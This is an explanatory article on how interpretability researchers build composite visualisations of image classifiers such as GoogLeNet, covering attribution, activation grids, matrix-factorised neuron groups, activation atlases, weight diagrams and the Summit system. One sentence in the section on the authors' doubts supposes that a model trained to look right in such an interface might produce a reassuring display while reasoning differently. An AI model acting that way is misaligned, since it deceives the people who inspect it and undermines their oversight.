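# Composite visualisations of how an image classifier combines features into a decision

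## What is a composite visualisation, and what is it made of?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers in which each layer computes new numbers from earlier ones. These intermediate steps come from training on example images, not from a programmer, so anyone who wants to know how a network arrived at a class has to work it out afterwards. A composite visualisation is a display for this purpose that shows several units of a network and how they relate to each other or to the output. A unit is whatever the display treats as one item, and a feature is the visual property a unit responds to, such as a curve, fur or a wheel.

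Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) use a photograph of a Labrador retriever as the running example in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They fed it to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One of its units responds to floppy ears, and that response raises the score for "Labrador retriever". A viewer can use a composite to investigate which of the detected features led to this class, and how. For the ear detector, that means finding which simpler features it drew on, where in the photograph it responded, and how much its response added to the score. The team picked GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so examples from it probably show the approach at its best.

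### From pixels to class scores

GoogLeNet is a convolutional network. Such a network starts from three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Its first layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. At a given position a filter multiplies the values in a small region by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant. In the usual design, which Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) lay out in their survey *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, a negative sum then becomes zero:

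activation = max(0, Σ weight × input + constant)

The activation measures how strongly the filter responds at that position. The network applies the same filter everywhere in the image, and this feature detector and all its responses make up one channel. The next layer repeats the operation on the channels of the first. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small window, often two by two, which shrinks the grid and lets later units cover more of the image.

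Repeating this step turns simple features into complex ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces several cases through GoogLeNet, which it calls InceptionV1. In one of the middle layers, a car detector's weights favour windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Dog-head detectors combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

The last layer gives one raw number per class, called the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum over all classes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) suggest in *Feature Visualization* that the logit can be read as the evidence for a class, and the probability as its likelihood given the evidence for every class. With two classes at logits 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 88%. If the second logit drops to −1, the first class rises to 98%,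 although its own logit has not changed. A composite that tracks probabilities can therefore make a feature appear to support "Labrador retriever" when it only lowers the logit for "tiger cat".

The activations of one convolutional layer form a block whose height and width correspond to positions in the image and whose depth corresponds to channels. Each cell is a neuron, which is one detector at one position. A sheet through the block is a channel, which contains one detector's responses at all positions. A column contains all the detectors' responses at one position. (Many authors say "neuron" when they mean a whole channel.) According to Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, a full account of the network's response to an image involves tens of thousands of neurons, and even the hundreds of channels can be too many to show.

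### How a vision transformer differs

Vision transformers do the same job with a different architecture. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and handled each patch the way a language model handles a word. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network maps each patch to a list of numbers (768 in the paper's smallest model) and adds a learned code for the patch's position. These lists are the tokens. An extra token, the class token, represents no patch, and the network computes the class scores from its final state.

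Each layer then updates the tokens in two steps:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

Here z is the current state of the tokens and "norm" rescales it. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Each adds its result to z. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the common description of it as a "communication channel" that every block reads from and writes to.

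With attention, any patch can use information from any other from the first layer on, whereas an early convolutional unit depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. The route to a class that a composite has to show can therefore jump across the image. There are also many more possible links to show. With 196 patches and a class token, a single attention head relates nearly 39,000 pairs of tokens, too many to read in a drawing, and each layer of the smallest model has 12 heads.

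### Two ways to picture a unit

A viewer can't tell what a unit detects from its index number. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a short post that shares its title with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, contrast "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with "the floppy ear detector fired". To get from the first description to the second, researchers need a picture of what the unit responds to, which they can obtain in two main ways.

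Feature visualisation makes a synthetic image that strongly activates a target, which can be a neuron, a channel or a class logit. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the target's activation, shifts all pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that activates the target but resembles nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore shifted, scaled and rotated the image slightly at each of 2,560 steps, so that the only patterns left were ones that still activated the target after such changes.

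Dataset examples are real images, or crops of them, that activate the unit strongly. They look natural and show variety, but they mix the cause of the activation with whatever tends to accompany it. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out that if the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, the viewer cannot tell whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. An optimised image has the advantage here because it contains only what raised the activation.

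A single optimised image can also mislead. For one GoogLeNet channel (unit 143 of the layer mixed4a), the optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once, with a penalty for similarity. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves. They mostly shared a fur texture. The dataset examples supported this, as they included a spoon whose colour and texture were close to those of dog fur. Using optimised images and dataset examples together is safer than using either alone.

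### Attribution, and what a heatmap leaves out

Neither kind of picture shows whether the unit affected the classifier's decision. A floppy-ear detector may respond strongly to a photograph and still have almost no effect on the winning class. Olah and Satyanarayan identified this gap in their earlier work on pictures of neurons, which did not show how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

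Attribution is meant to fill that gap. It is an estimate of how much one unit contributed to another unit or to a logit. The simplest version, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used throughout, multiplies the unit's activation by the slope of the logit with respect to that activation:

attribution = activation × (change in logit ÷ small change in activation)

A unit with activation 4 and slope 0.5 gets an attribution of 2, and a unit with a negative slope counts against the class. The estimate assumes that the slope would stay the same if the activation fell to zero. This is nearly true between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. Across more layers, the attribution can depend on the path along which the activations change. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues judged from experience that this was not a dominating problem for high-level features near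 the output, but they conceded that no attribution method looked clearly right.

Ablation is a more direct check. The researcher sets the unit to zero, or to a typical value such as its median over many images, then reruns the network and measures what changed. Every unit or group of units needs a separate run, which is one reason most composites start from attribution.

The most familiar display of attribution is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the class score. Unlike a picture of a unit, a heatmap doesn't show what was detected, because it adds up the contributions of all channels at each position to give a single value. A bright patch over the Labrador's ear could be a response to the ear's shape, its fur or the edge between ear and background. Scoring whole channels instead of positions shows which detectors mattered, but not where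 in the image they responded. Most composites are designed to keep both kinds of information while showing few enough items for a person to take in.

### Units that respond to several things

Composite visualisations work best when each unit has one meaning, but many units are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. The standard example is channel 55 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues checked whether cats and cars shared a subtle property that explained the response. The optimised images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common. A unit that responds to dog heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic, because both are cases of one thing and a single label fits.

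A one-picture label is risky for a polysemantic unit because the picture may show only one of its meanings. Suppose a composite labels channel 55 with a cat's face. For a photograph of a sports car, the composite then presents a cat as evidence for the car, and the viewer may wrongly conclude that the network mixes up the two. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, found a neuron near the output of another convolutional network, ResNet-50, whose strongest examples are images of lipsticks and of boars. They warn that viewers can miss the weaker meaning when the other dominates. Links between polysemantic units are even harder to interpret, because if two linked units have five meanings each, the single line between them stands for 25 possible connections, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues point out. They suspect that networks mix features in this way to store more features than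 they have neurons, which is known as superposition.

The problem is more common in some networks than in others, and the measurements are rough. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) reports that later layers of ResNet-50 are more polysemantic than earlier ones. One of the three parts of its index compares how well a unit's top image patches cluster before and after a random rotation of the data. The finding deserves little weight because rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so this part can hardly separate real clusters from chance.

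Better evidence comes from Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They matched neurons that respond alike in independently trained vision transformers, then showed a language model, GPT-5.4, the top 20 images for samples of matched and unmatched neurons and asked whether each neuron had a single coherent meaning. As the networks grew, the share judged coherent rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. Matched neurons also became a smaller share of the total. By the fitted curves, a network with ten times as many neurons had only three to five times as many matched ones. Because the judge was an AI model, the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than the percentages. If the trend holds, larger transformers contain more neurons that one picture can safely label, but these are a shrinking minority of all their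 neurons.

### Three choices behind every composite

Anyone who builds a composite has to decide which units to show, how to picture them and how to link them. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues describe the design space in more detail, but their interfaces and most later ones can be compared on these three choices.

The choice of units affects how much detail a composite visualisation shows and how easy it is to read. Showing every neuron preserves all the detail but overwhelms the viewer, while showing whole channels or whole positions reduces the number of units but loses information. Groups of channels that tend to respond together are a compromise. Learned directions are another. These are weighted combinations of neurons that may have a single meaning even when the individual neurons do not. Many come from sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to find such directions.

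The designer can represent each unit with feature visualisations, dataset examples or words. An interface that pairs each activation with a picture of its unit is called a semantic dictionary. Words are the most compact option, but they can hide differences between units. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in the ear's droop, length and surroundings, and the label "floppy ear" would make them look identical.

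Links can come from the network's weights or from attribution. Weights are fixed after training, so a weight-based link from "wheel" to "car" is the same for every image, whereas attribution depends on what the image activates. In a feature graph, units are nodes arranged by layer, and the edges between them are estimated influences. Feature graphs are also called attribution graphs or circuits, but the terms are used loosely. A circuit in *Zoom In* has weights on its edges, whereas the circuits in the residual replacement paper have estimated effects on one class score.

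### One prediction or a whole class

A composite can show how a network classified one photograph or how it tends to recognise a class, and the two can look alike. If a photograph shows a car in tall grass that hides its wheels, a graph of that prediction may contain windows but no wheels. A graph of the class "sports car" should contain both, although some photographs of sports cars will activate only part of it. A viewer who mistakes the first graph for the second would wrongly conclude that the network ignores wheels.

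The choice of units can determine which of the two a display can show. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues computed their groups of neurons afresh for every image and warned that reusing them on another image would not be effective. Group 3 in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, so nobody can average the groups over a thousand photographs of Labradors to find what their classifications have in common. That requires units that keep their meaning from image to image, as channels and learned directions do to the extent that they are not polysemantic.

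## How can one interface show both what a network detects and what it uses?

Until 2018, researchers mostly treated pictures of units and attribution maps as separate tools. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined them in one display. The pictures represent what GoogLeNet detected, and attribution determines which pictures appear and how they connect to each other and to a class. The photograph in Google's post on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows a puppy and a kitten, so "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" are both candidate labels, and a viewer can ask what favoured one over the other.

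### What the network detects

The semantic dictionary is the simplest of the interfaces. The viewer points at a position in the photograph, and the display lists the channels that respond there, strongest first, each with its activation and its feature visualisation. The feature visualisations depend on the channel and not on the photograph, so a designer can render them once per layer and reuse them for every new image.

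The team preferred pictures to words partly because some features have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. Other learned features may match no concept that people have.

A dictionary covers only one position at a time, so the team also built activation grids, which cover the whole photograph. For each position, an optimiser makes one image for the entire column of activations, weighting every channel by how strongly it fired there. These images form the grid. In one version, the area of each cell depends on the magnitude of its column (the square root of the sum of its squared activations), so cells shrink where the network detected little. The grids show edges in the early layers and object parts in the later ones.

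Some of what a viewer sees in a grid comes from how it is drawn. *Activation Grids*, a code notebook from the same project, starts with a version that optimises each cell separately. Neighbouring cells can then show one snout facing left and another facing right, because both images produce nearly the same activations. The improved version builds each cell from its own pattern and patterns shared with similar cells. Any cell can still become any image, but matching images are easier to find. This makes the grid easier to read, but a dog's head that continues smoothly across four cells is weak evidence that the network represents one continuous head.

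### What the network uses

To show why one class beat another, the interfaces apply the attribution rule introduced above, activation times slope, to each class separately. Here is an invented example with three channels:

| Channel | Activation | Slope for Labrador | Slope for tiger cat | Attribution to Labrador | Attribution to tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
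| Fur | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stripes | 2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | | | | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Fur has the highest activation and would come first in a semantic dictionary. It adds the same amount to both classes, though, so it does nothing to separate them. The floppy-ear channel favours the Labrador by 3.0 and the stripes channel favours the cat by 2.6, which leaves the Labrador ahead by 0.4. (The totals are linear estimates of what these channels contributed, and they need not match the logits.)

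In a real layer, the rule gives one product for every neuron, that is, for every combination of position and channel. The display can add these products up in either direction:

attribution of a position = Σ over channels (activation × slope)

attribution of a channel = Σ over positions (activation × slope)

Summing attribution over channels produces a heatmap. Heatmaps usually score individual pixels for a single class, and the team objected to both choices. A pixel means little apart from its neighbours, and its value changes with brightness and contrast. A map for one class also doesn't let the viewer examine a point more closely. The team therefore computed attribution from positions in the hidden layers to all 1,000 classes, then compressed the 1,000 numbers for each position into an overlay on the activation grid. When the viewer hovers over a cell, a legend lists the classes that this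 position supports most, and further maps show how it relates to positions in other layers.

These position maps use approximations of GoogLeNet's slopes. Max pooling gives a slope only to the largest value in each window, so maps made from the exact slopes are noisy and have a checkerboard pattern. To avoid this, the team shared the slope among all values in the window in proportion to their activations, and cancelled the remaining checkerboard. This smoothing alone should cause some disagreement between such a map and an ablation.

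Summing the attributions over all positions gives an attribution for each channel. The interface shows the pictures of the channels that contributed most to the class. Hovering over a picture overlays that channel's activations on the photograph and lists the classes the channel supports. Clicking it shows the channels in lower layers that contributed most to this channel and the channels in higher layers that it supported most. These attributions between layers are calculated the same way, but with the slope of a unit in a higher layer instead of the slope of a logit.

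The channel display lets the viewer see that a floppy-ear detector contributed to the classification, check that it responded at the puppy's ear, and compare its effect on "tiger cat", whereas a heatmap would only mark the area around the ear. This would be especially useful when the network makes a mistake. Suppose it labels a photograph of a cushion "Labrador retriever" and the heatmap marks the cushion. An ear detector may have misfired on a fold in the cloth, or a fabric detector may have responded correctly and supported the class because many dogs in the training photographs lay on cushions. These problems need different remedies, but the heatmap could look the same in both cases.

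### Showing too much or adding up too much

Many of these examples use the layer mixed4d, which has 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, or 103,488 neurons. The team estimated that even with neurons grouped by channel, a person would need hours to go through the many channels that each affect the output only slightly.

Summing can, however, hide important contributions. If a channel contributes +3 at the puppy and −3 at the kitten, its total is zero, and a display that keeps only the highest totals will omit it. The team regarded some loss of information as unavoidable, but a designer can choose what to lose. Grouping by position or channel is convenient because the network is already organised that way, but other groupings may lose less information while displaying the same number of items.

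To find such groupings, they used non-negative matrix factorisation. For mixed4d, the procedure starts by flattening the block of activations into a matrix A with one row per position and one column per channel. It then approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices:

A (196 × 528) ≈ W (196 × 6) × H (6 × 528)

Each of the six groups has a column in W and a row in H. The column, reshaped into the 14 by 14 grid, maps where the group is active. The row lists how much of each channel the group contains, and an optimiser can turn that mixture into a picture. Together, W and H hold 4,344 numbers, about 4% as many as A. An algorithm adjusts W and H to make the squared difference between A and W × H as small as it can, while keeping all their entries at or above zero.

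For example, with three channels (ear, fur and stripes), group 1 could be the mixture (2, 1, 0) and group 2 the mixture (0, 1, 2). A position with activations (4, 2, 0) is then twice group 1, and a position with (2, 2, 2) is the sum of the two groups. Fur belongs to both groups, and the factorisation divides its activation between them according to which other channels are active at that position. A display of whole channels would have to show all the fur in the photograph as one item.

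The ban on negative numbers suits GoogLeNet, whose activations are never negative either. It also means each group can only add to the reproduced activations, so none can cancel another. Without the ban, six groups could reproduce the activations more closely. The team kept it because the resulting groups seemed to them more independent and meaningful, a judgement based on experience rather than measurement.

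Once the groups exist, the interface can estimate how much each one contributed to a class. It multiplies each activation in the group by the corresponding slope and adds the products. The viewer sees a few pictures, each with a location and an effect on the competing classes.

What the groups leave out depends on which matrix is factorised. Factorising activations preserves what the network detected, factorising slopes preserves what would change its behaviour, and factorising attributions preserves what caused the present output. Slopes and attributions can be negative, so the standard algorithm must be adapted for them. The team factorises activations for its main diagram, so a large lawn behind a dog could get its own group despite having little effect on the class, while a small but decisive detail could end up inside a larger group.

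### Connecting groups across layers

Groups that summarise two layers well separately may not fit together. A group in the earlier layer might combine the puppy's ears with the kitten's, while the later layer has one group for each animal. A line from the ears to both animals would be correct but explain little. The team wanted "compatible" groups, where those in the earlier layer combine naturally into those in the later one.

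Their method starts with a finished set of groups in the later layer, say six, and goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the attribution from every neuron in the earlier layer to each of the six later groups.
2. Split the neuron's activation into six parts, in proportion to the absolute size of those attributions. With only two later groups and attributions of 2 and −1, an activation of 6 becomes 4 and 2.
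3. Put the parts in separate columns. A matrix with 528 columns now has 3,168.
4. Factorise this wider matrix, then merge the six copies of each channel again to obtain ordinary groups.

Activity that feeds the puppy group is now in different columns from activity that feeds the kitten group, even when both come from the same channel, so the factorisation tends to separate them. A Sankey diagram shows the result as bands running from the groups in one layer to those in the next, with the width of each band representing an amount.

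The team said they were not confident that they had found the right definition of compatibility and would not be surprised if later work replaced it. One reason for caution is that the second step uses absolute values, so a neuron that strongly suppresses a later group counts towards that group as much as one that strongly supports it. An early group can therefore mix supporting and suppressing activity, whose effects partly cancel in the band that the viewer sees. Because each photograph needs its own groups, it also needs its own flow diagram.

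The idea of using groups as units has outlasted this particular method. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also moved from single neurons to groups, partly because neurons can be polysemantic, and studied how the groups interact.

### A grammar for designing interfaces

The dictionary, the grids and the flow diagram all combine the same few parts, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* sets out as a grammar. An interface consists of elements. Each element displays a type of content, such as activations or attributions, in a particular style, such as feature visualisation or an ordinary chart. It also has a substrate, which is a layer divided into neurons, positions, channels or groups. Operations such as filtering reduce or rearrange what appears.

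A semantic dictionary shows the activations of individual neurons as feature visualisations. The interface that compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" filters the channels of layer mixed4d by their attribution to the two classes and shows the remaining channels as feature visualisations. Hovering over a channel also shows how strongly it activates at each position in the image.

The grammar helps a designer notice combinations that nobody has built. For instance, researchers already had methods for estimating which training images most influenced a classification. If a designer treats training images as another substrate, an interface could also show which of them caused the floppy-ear detector to fire, or caused that detector to support "Labrador retriever". The team described this possibility but did not build the interface.

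*ChannelExplorer* (2026) draws a network's layers as connected nodes and has three main views: a scatterplot of activation summaries, a matrix of how much the activations for different images overlap, and a heatmap of channels. Its example shows overlapping clusters for shark classes, which suggests that the network may confuse them. All three views show activations, so they can help a user find classes that the network represents similarly. But a channel that is active for only one class may still contribute nothing to that class's logit, and checking this requires attribution or ablation.

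### The authors' own doubts

The team called their interfaces speculative. One of their two questions about the parts was whether a unit means the same thing in different photographs and whether its picture captures that meaning. They had checked many GoogLeNet units using varied optimised images and dataset examples of different strengths, but they knew that others were polysemantic. They suggested showing several pictures for each unit, or replacing neurons in the dictionary with directions that separate the meanings better. They also noted that adversarial inputs can fool features, just as they can fool whole models. They thought an imperfect detector could still be useful, and that seeing it misfire can be informative.

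The other question was whether attribution itself makes sense, since an output can depend on combinations of inputs. Suppose a car unit's activation equals the smaller of its window input, 3, and its wheel input, 2. Activation times slope gives the wheel a credit of 2 and the window none, because a small change in the window input would have no effect. Yet setting either input to zero would reduce the unit's activation to zero. Other attribution rules would divide the credit differently, and the interfaces could use any of them.

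A display can mislead even if each of its parts is correct. The team's criterion was that people who use the information on the screen should not form false beliefs about the model. A display of six groups with clear pictures could easily fail this test if a viewer assumed that nothing else had influenced the classification. The article reports no experiment with users, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Stricter standards would apply if developers trained a model to look right in such an interface, because the model might learn to produce a reassuring display without reasoning as the display suggests.

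### From one photograph to a million

All the displays so far start from a single photograph. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues extended the approach to many images in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They fed one million training images to the same network and took the activations at one random position in each. The UMAP algorithm arranged these million sets of activations on a flat map so that similar ones tended to lie close together. They then drew a grid over the map, averaged the activations within each cell and made a feature visualisation of the average. They also averaged the attributions in each cell and labelled the cell with the class that this average supported most.

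A viewer can use an atlas to look for the features that support a class. The mixed4d cells with the strongest attribution to "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The window cells support "streetcar" even more strongly, so water accounts for much of the distinction between the two classes. Atlases of different layers also suggest how features combine. In the middle layer mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate cells that both support "sandbar", and by mixed5b a single cell shows them together.

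The atlases led to an experiment that supports them better than plausible pictures alone would. While comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", the team noticed a shark feature that looked like a baseball. They guessed that one detector responded to both red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

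The team then tried ten patches on 1,000 images for each of several such pairs of classes. The patches produced the intended class in about two of five images, and in about half when the team could choose the best corner and size. Since the people who found the patches had also designed the atlas, and not every pair of classes yielded a patch, the result shows that an expert can get a correct prediction from an atlas, but not how often an ordinary user would.

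Averaging reintroduces the information loss that the groups were meant to limit. Each cell's label is a mean over many contexts, and the labels are close to arbitrary in early layers, where a texture alone is weak evidence of the class. The layout depends on the UMAP settings and grid size, and features that are rare in the sample may not appear. An atlas also doesn't show how the network builds its activations from separate channels. Most importantly for following a classification, the atlases of two layers share no layout and are not linked. A viewer can see sand and water in one atlas and their combination in the next, but has to guess that the first two features produced the third.

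## How can features be linked in general, not just for one image?

A viewer comparing activation atlases of two neighbouring layers can only guess that sand and water combine into "sandbar". The network's weights are a better guide because they determine how strongly each channel feeds the channels of the next layer. Researchers have also drawn links by counting which inputs were strongest across all images of a class, and by sorting pieces of those images into concepts and testing how one concept affects another. All these links apply beyond a single image, but a line from "wheel" to "car" can represent a weight, a count or a measured effect, depending on the graph.

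### Reading a car detector from its weights

In a convolutional layer, the link between two channels is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A response in the earlier channel at a given position excites the later channel if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues used such grids to work out how GoogLeNet's car detector, in layer mixed4c, combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels from the layer below so that it responds to windows above wheels.

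A toy version with made-up weights and only two rows shows why the grids matter:

| Input | Weight in top row | Weight in bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Window | +2 | −1 |
| Car body | +1 | +1 |
| Wheel | −1 | +2 |

An upright car has windows above, wheels below and bodywork in both rows. If each of these inputs is 1, the weights add up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6. If the photograph is upside down, the sum is −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. A drawing that replaced each grid with one line, as thick as the sum of its weights, would show +1 for windows, +2 for the body and +1 for wheels, but not that the arrangement of the parts matters.

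A researcher can test an interpretation of the weights by predicting what editing them will do. Olah and colleagues went further and set all the weights of a GoogLeNet curve detector by hand, based on their interpretation of the trained weights. In the trained network, the weights from an early, cruder curve detector to a later one are positive along a curve, so the later unit responds when short pieces of curve line up along that path. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit at the same points. The hand-set detector behaved much like the original. This is better evidence than a readable diagram, although the original detectors also had many smaller weights that the team could not explain.

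### Choosing which weights to draw

Two layers of 500 channels each, connected by 5-by-5 grids of weights, have 6.25 million weights between them. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe ways to reduce these to something a person can read. They usually start with one output channel, pick the input channels with the largest weights, and draw each grid next to feature visualisations of the two channels. The visualisations identify the channels, as variable names identify values in a computer program. Placing several grids side by side lets a viewer compare inputs, and a table of grids can show how two families of units interact, such as early and later curve detectors in every orientation.

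A visualisation can also show one picture per position instead of one grid per input. At each position, the weights for all the inputs form a direction, and an optimiser can turn that direction into an image. For a car detector, this gives a grid of small images with windows above wheels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes similar grids from activations instead of weights. A weight grid is compact, but it fails when one position responds to two very different things.

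Factorising the weights helps when several units are built from the same components. Voss and colleagues did this for six high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. This contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The six units were largely different arrangements of two factors, one for fine detail and one for smoothness. However, a factor can mix unrelated or opposite features, and if every unit has its own factors, it is hard to combine the results into a picture of the whole network.

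### Links that skip a layer

Related units are not always in adjacent layers. GoogLeNet has bottleneck layers, for instance, which squeeze many channels into a few to make the next convolution cheaper. Those few channels are often polysemantic, so it is easier to step over them. To do this, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights on either side of the layer and add up the products, as if the network did nothing else in between:

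expanded weight (A → C) = Σ over B [weight (A → B) × weight (B → C)]

Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than the direct weights. Unit 208 of layer mixed3b responds to black and white in the centre of its view. Its strongest direct inputs are several detectors that contrast black and white with colour, each with its own grid. The expanded weights to the layer before those inputs show that together they test for the absence of colour in the centre.

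Multiplying the weights leaves out the step that turns negative sums into zero, which can hide a real link. Suppose that a fine texture excites one edge detector with a weight of 2 and inhibits its mirror image with a weight of −2, and that a boundary detector adds up both with a weight of 1. The expanded weight from the texture to the boundary detector is 2 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 0. But if the texture's activation is 3, the first edge detector's activation is 6 and the other's is zero, so the boundary detector receives 6. Voss and colleagues found such a cancellation in a real boundary detector, where a strong influence from two layers back almost disappeared in the expanded weights. Using the slope for a particular image instead gives a correct local answer, but the link no longer holds for every input.

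### When the labels or the weights are incomplete

A weight is exact, but viewers interpret it through the pictures of the two features it connects, which can be wrong or incomplete. For example, GoogLeNet has a car detector in mixed4c but no pure car unit in the next layer to receive its output. According to Olah and colleagues, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. A graph that labels these units "dog" would correctly draw a line from "car" to "dog", but the line would confuse viewers.

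*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats polysemantic neurons as a central difficulty for anyone who wants to understand a network through its weights. Learned directions are one way out. If *a* and *b* list how much of each neuron two directions contain, the link between them is a weighted sum of the links between the neurons:

link (a → b) = Σ over i and j [a(i) × weight (i → j) × b(j)]

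*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes how features from sparse autoencoders can take the place of neurons in this calculation. It also describes a route through ablation. The researcher removes the direction that belongs to a feature, finds the direction in the next layer that changes most, and looks up the feature closest to it. This needs images to run on, so the links are only as general as the images. (For vision transformers, cross-layer transcoders also allow graphs that do not depend on the input.)

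Drawings of weights also leave out the many small ones, and Voss and colleagues did not know how much was hidden there. They hoped that sparse networks, which have few non-zero weights, would reduce the problem. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues later trained language models with most weights held at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. After removing everything a simple task did not need, they often found neurons that matched natural concepts, connected by a few easily understood links.

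Existing image classifiers are dense, so this result does not directly help to interpret them. The team tried to connect a sparse model's layers to a dense model's, so that the sparse model could stand in for the dense one, but the results are preliminary and the experiments used language models.

### Counting the strongest inputs for a class

Weights alone also don't show which parts of a network matter for a particular class. The car detector has the same inputs whether the class is "sports car" or "fire engine". *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) therefore summarises the network's behaviour over all the images of a class. The paper's interactive system, Summit, covers GoogLeNet's 1,000 classes and the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet dataset. It draws one graph per class, with channels from nine layers as nodes.

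For each image, Summit first records each channel's highest activation at any position. It uses the maximum rather than the mean because averaging can dilute the signal from a relevant channel, such as a wheel detector that fires strongly at one small wheel.

It then selects the most active channels in each layer. Suppose a layer has four channels, with maxima of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the threshold is 80%. Dividing the maxima by their total of 10 gives shares of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, so the two strongest channels reach the threshold exactly. The paper's formula selects as many channels as fit within the threshold, which is two. But in the paper's written description, the system adds channels until the sum *exceeds* the threshold, which takes three.

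The team used a threshold of 3% because a few channels usually had much higher maxima than the rest. At that level, the discrepancy between the formula and the description in words could matter more. If the strongest channel has a share of 4%, the formula selects no channel, while the description selects that one. For each class, Summit then counts the images in which it selected each channel.

The links come from a separate count. Before a convolutional channel applies its cut-off at zero, its value at each position is the sum of contributions from all the channels in the layer below. Each contribution is a map of its own, which Summit obtains by sliding the weight grid for that pair of channels over the activations of the earlier one. It keeps only the highest value:

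influence (A → B) = maximum over positions of [activations of A ∗ weights from A to B]

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution. For each image, Summit finds the five channels that most influence each channel B and adds one to the count for each of those links. So if the wheel detector is among the car detector's five strongest inputs in 700 of 1,200 images, the edge between them gets a weight of 700. GoogLeNet's layers contain inner layers. When a route passes through one of these, Summit uses the smaller of the route's two counts.

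The result is a graph with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand edges, which nobody could read. Summit reduces it with personalised PageRank, a variant of the method that Google first used to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who moves from channel to channel and prefers edges with high weights. Every so often the walker jumps to some other channel instead, with a preference for those that have high activation counts. A channel's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

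score (B) = (1 − d) × p(B) + d × Σ over A [score (A) × weight (A → B) ÷ total weight of edges leaving A]

Here p(B) is the chance that a jump ends at B, and d is the chance of following an edge, typically 0.85. A channel can score well because it is often active or because heavy edges lead to it from other important channels. Before setting p, Summit divides each activation count by the highest count in its layer. Otherwise the first and last layers, which have neighbours on only one side, would score too low. Summit runs the calculation for 100 rounds and keeps each layer's top channels, up to 7.5% of the layer's total score.

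The display arranges these channels in rows, with the layer nearest the output at the top. Each channel appears as a feature visualisation whose size depends on its activation count, and thicker lines show higher influence counts. Hovering over a channel highlights its links and brings up ten dataset examples. If the graph is still too crowded, the viewer can remove the less important channels with a slider.

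### The fish and the fingers

GoogLeNet is good at recognising the tench, a yellow-brown fish. When Hohman and colleagues followed its graph upwards from the first layer, they found no fish or water features at first, but many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Fish and scale detectors did not appear until layer mixed4d, and these responded to the fish's body, not its eyes, face or fins. The graph also contained a "hands holding fish" feature with links from lower features for scales, people and fish. The team then found that most of the training photographs of tench show a person holding the fish.

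They compared this with the lionfish, which has venomous spines and which people don't normally hold. The lionfish graph had no people detectors and few detectors for parts of fish. Instead, it showed detectors for stripes and quills feeding an "orange fish" channel near the output.

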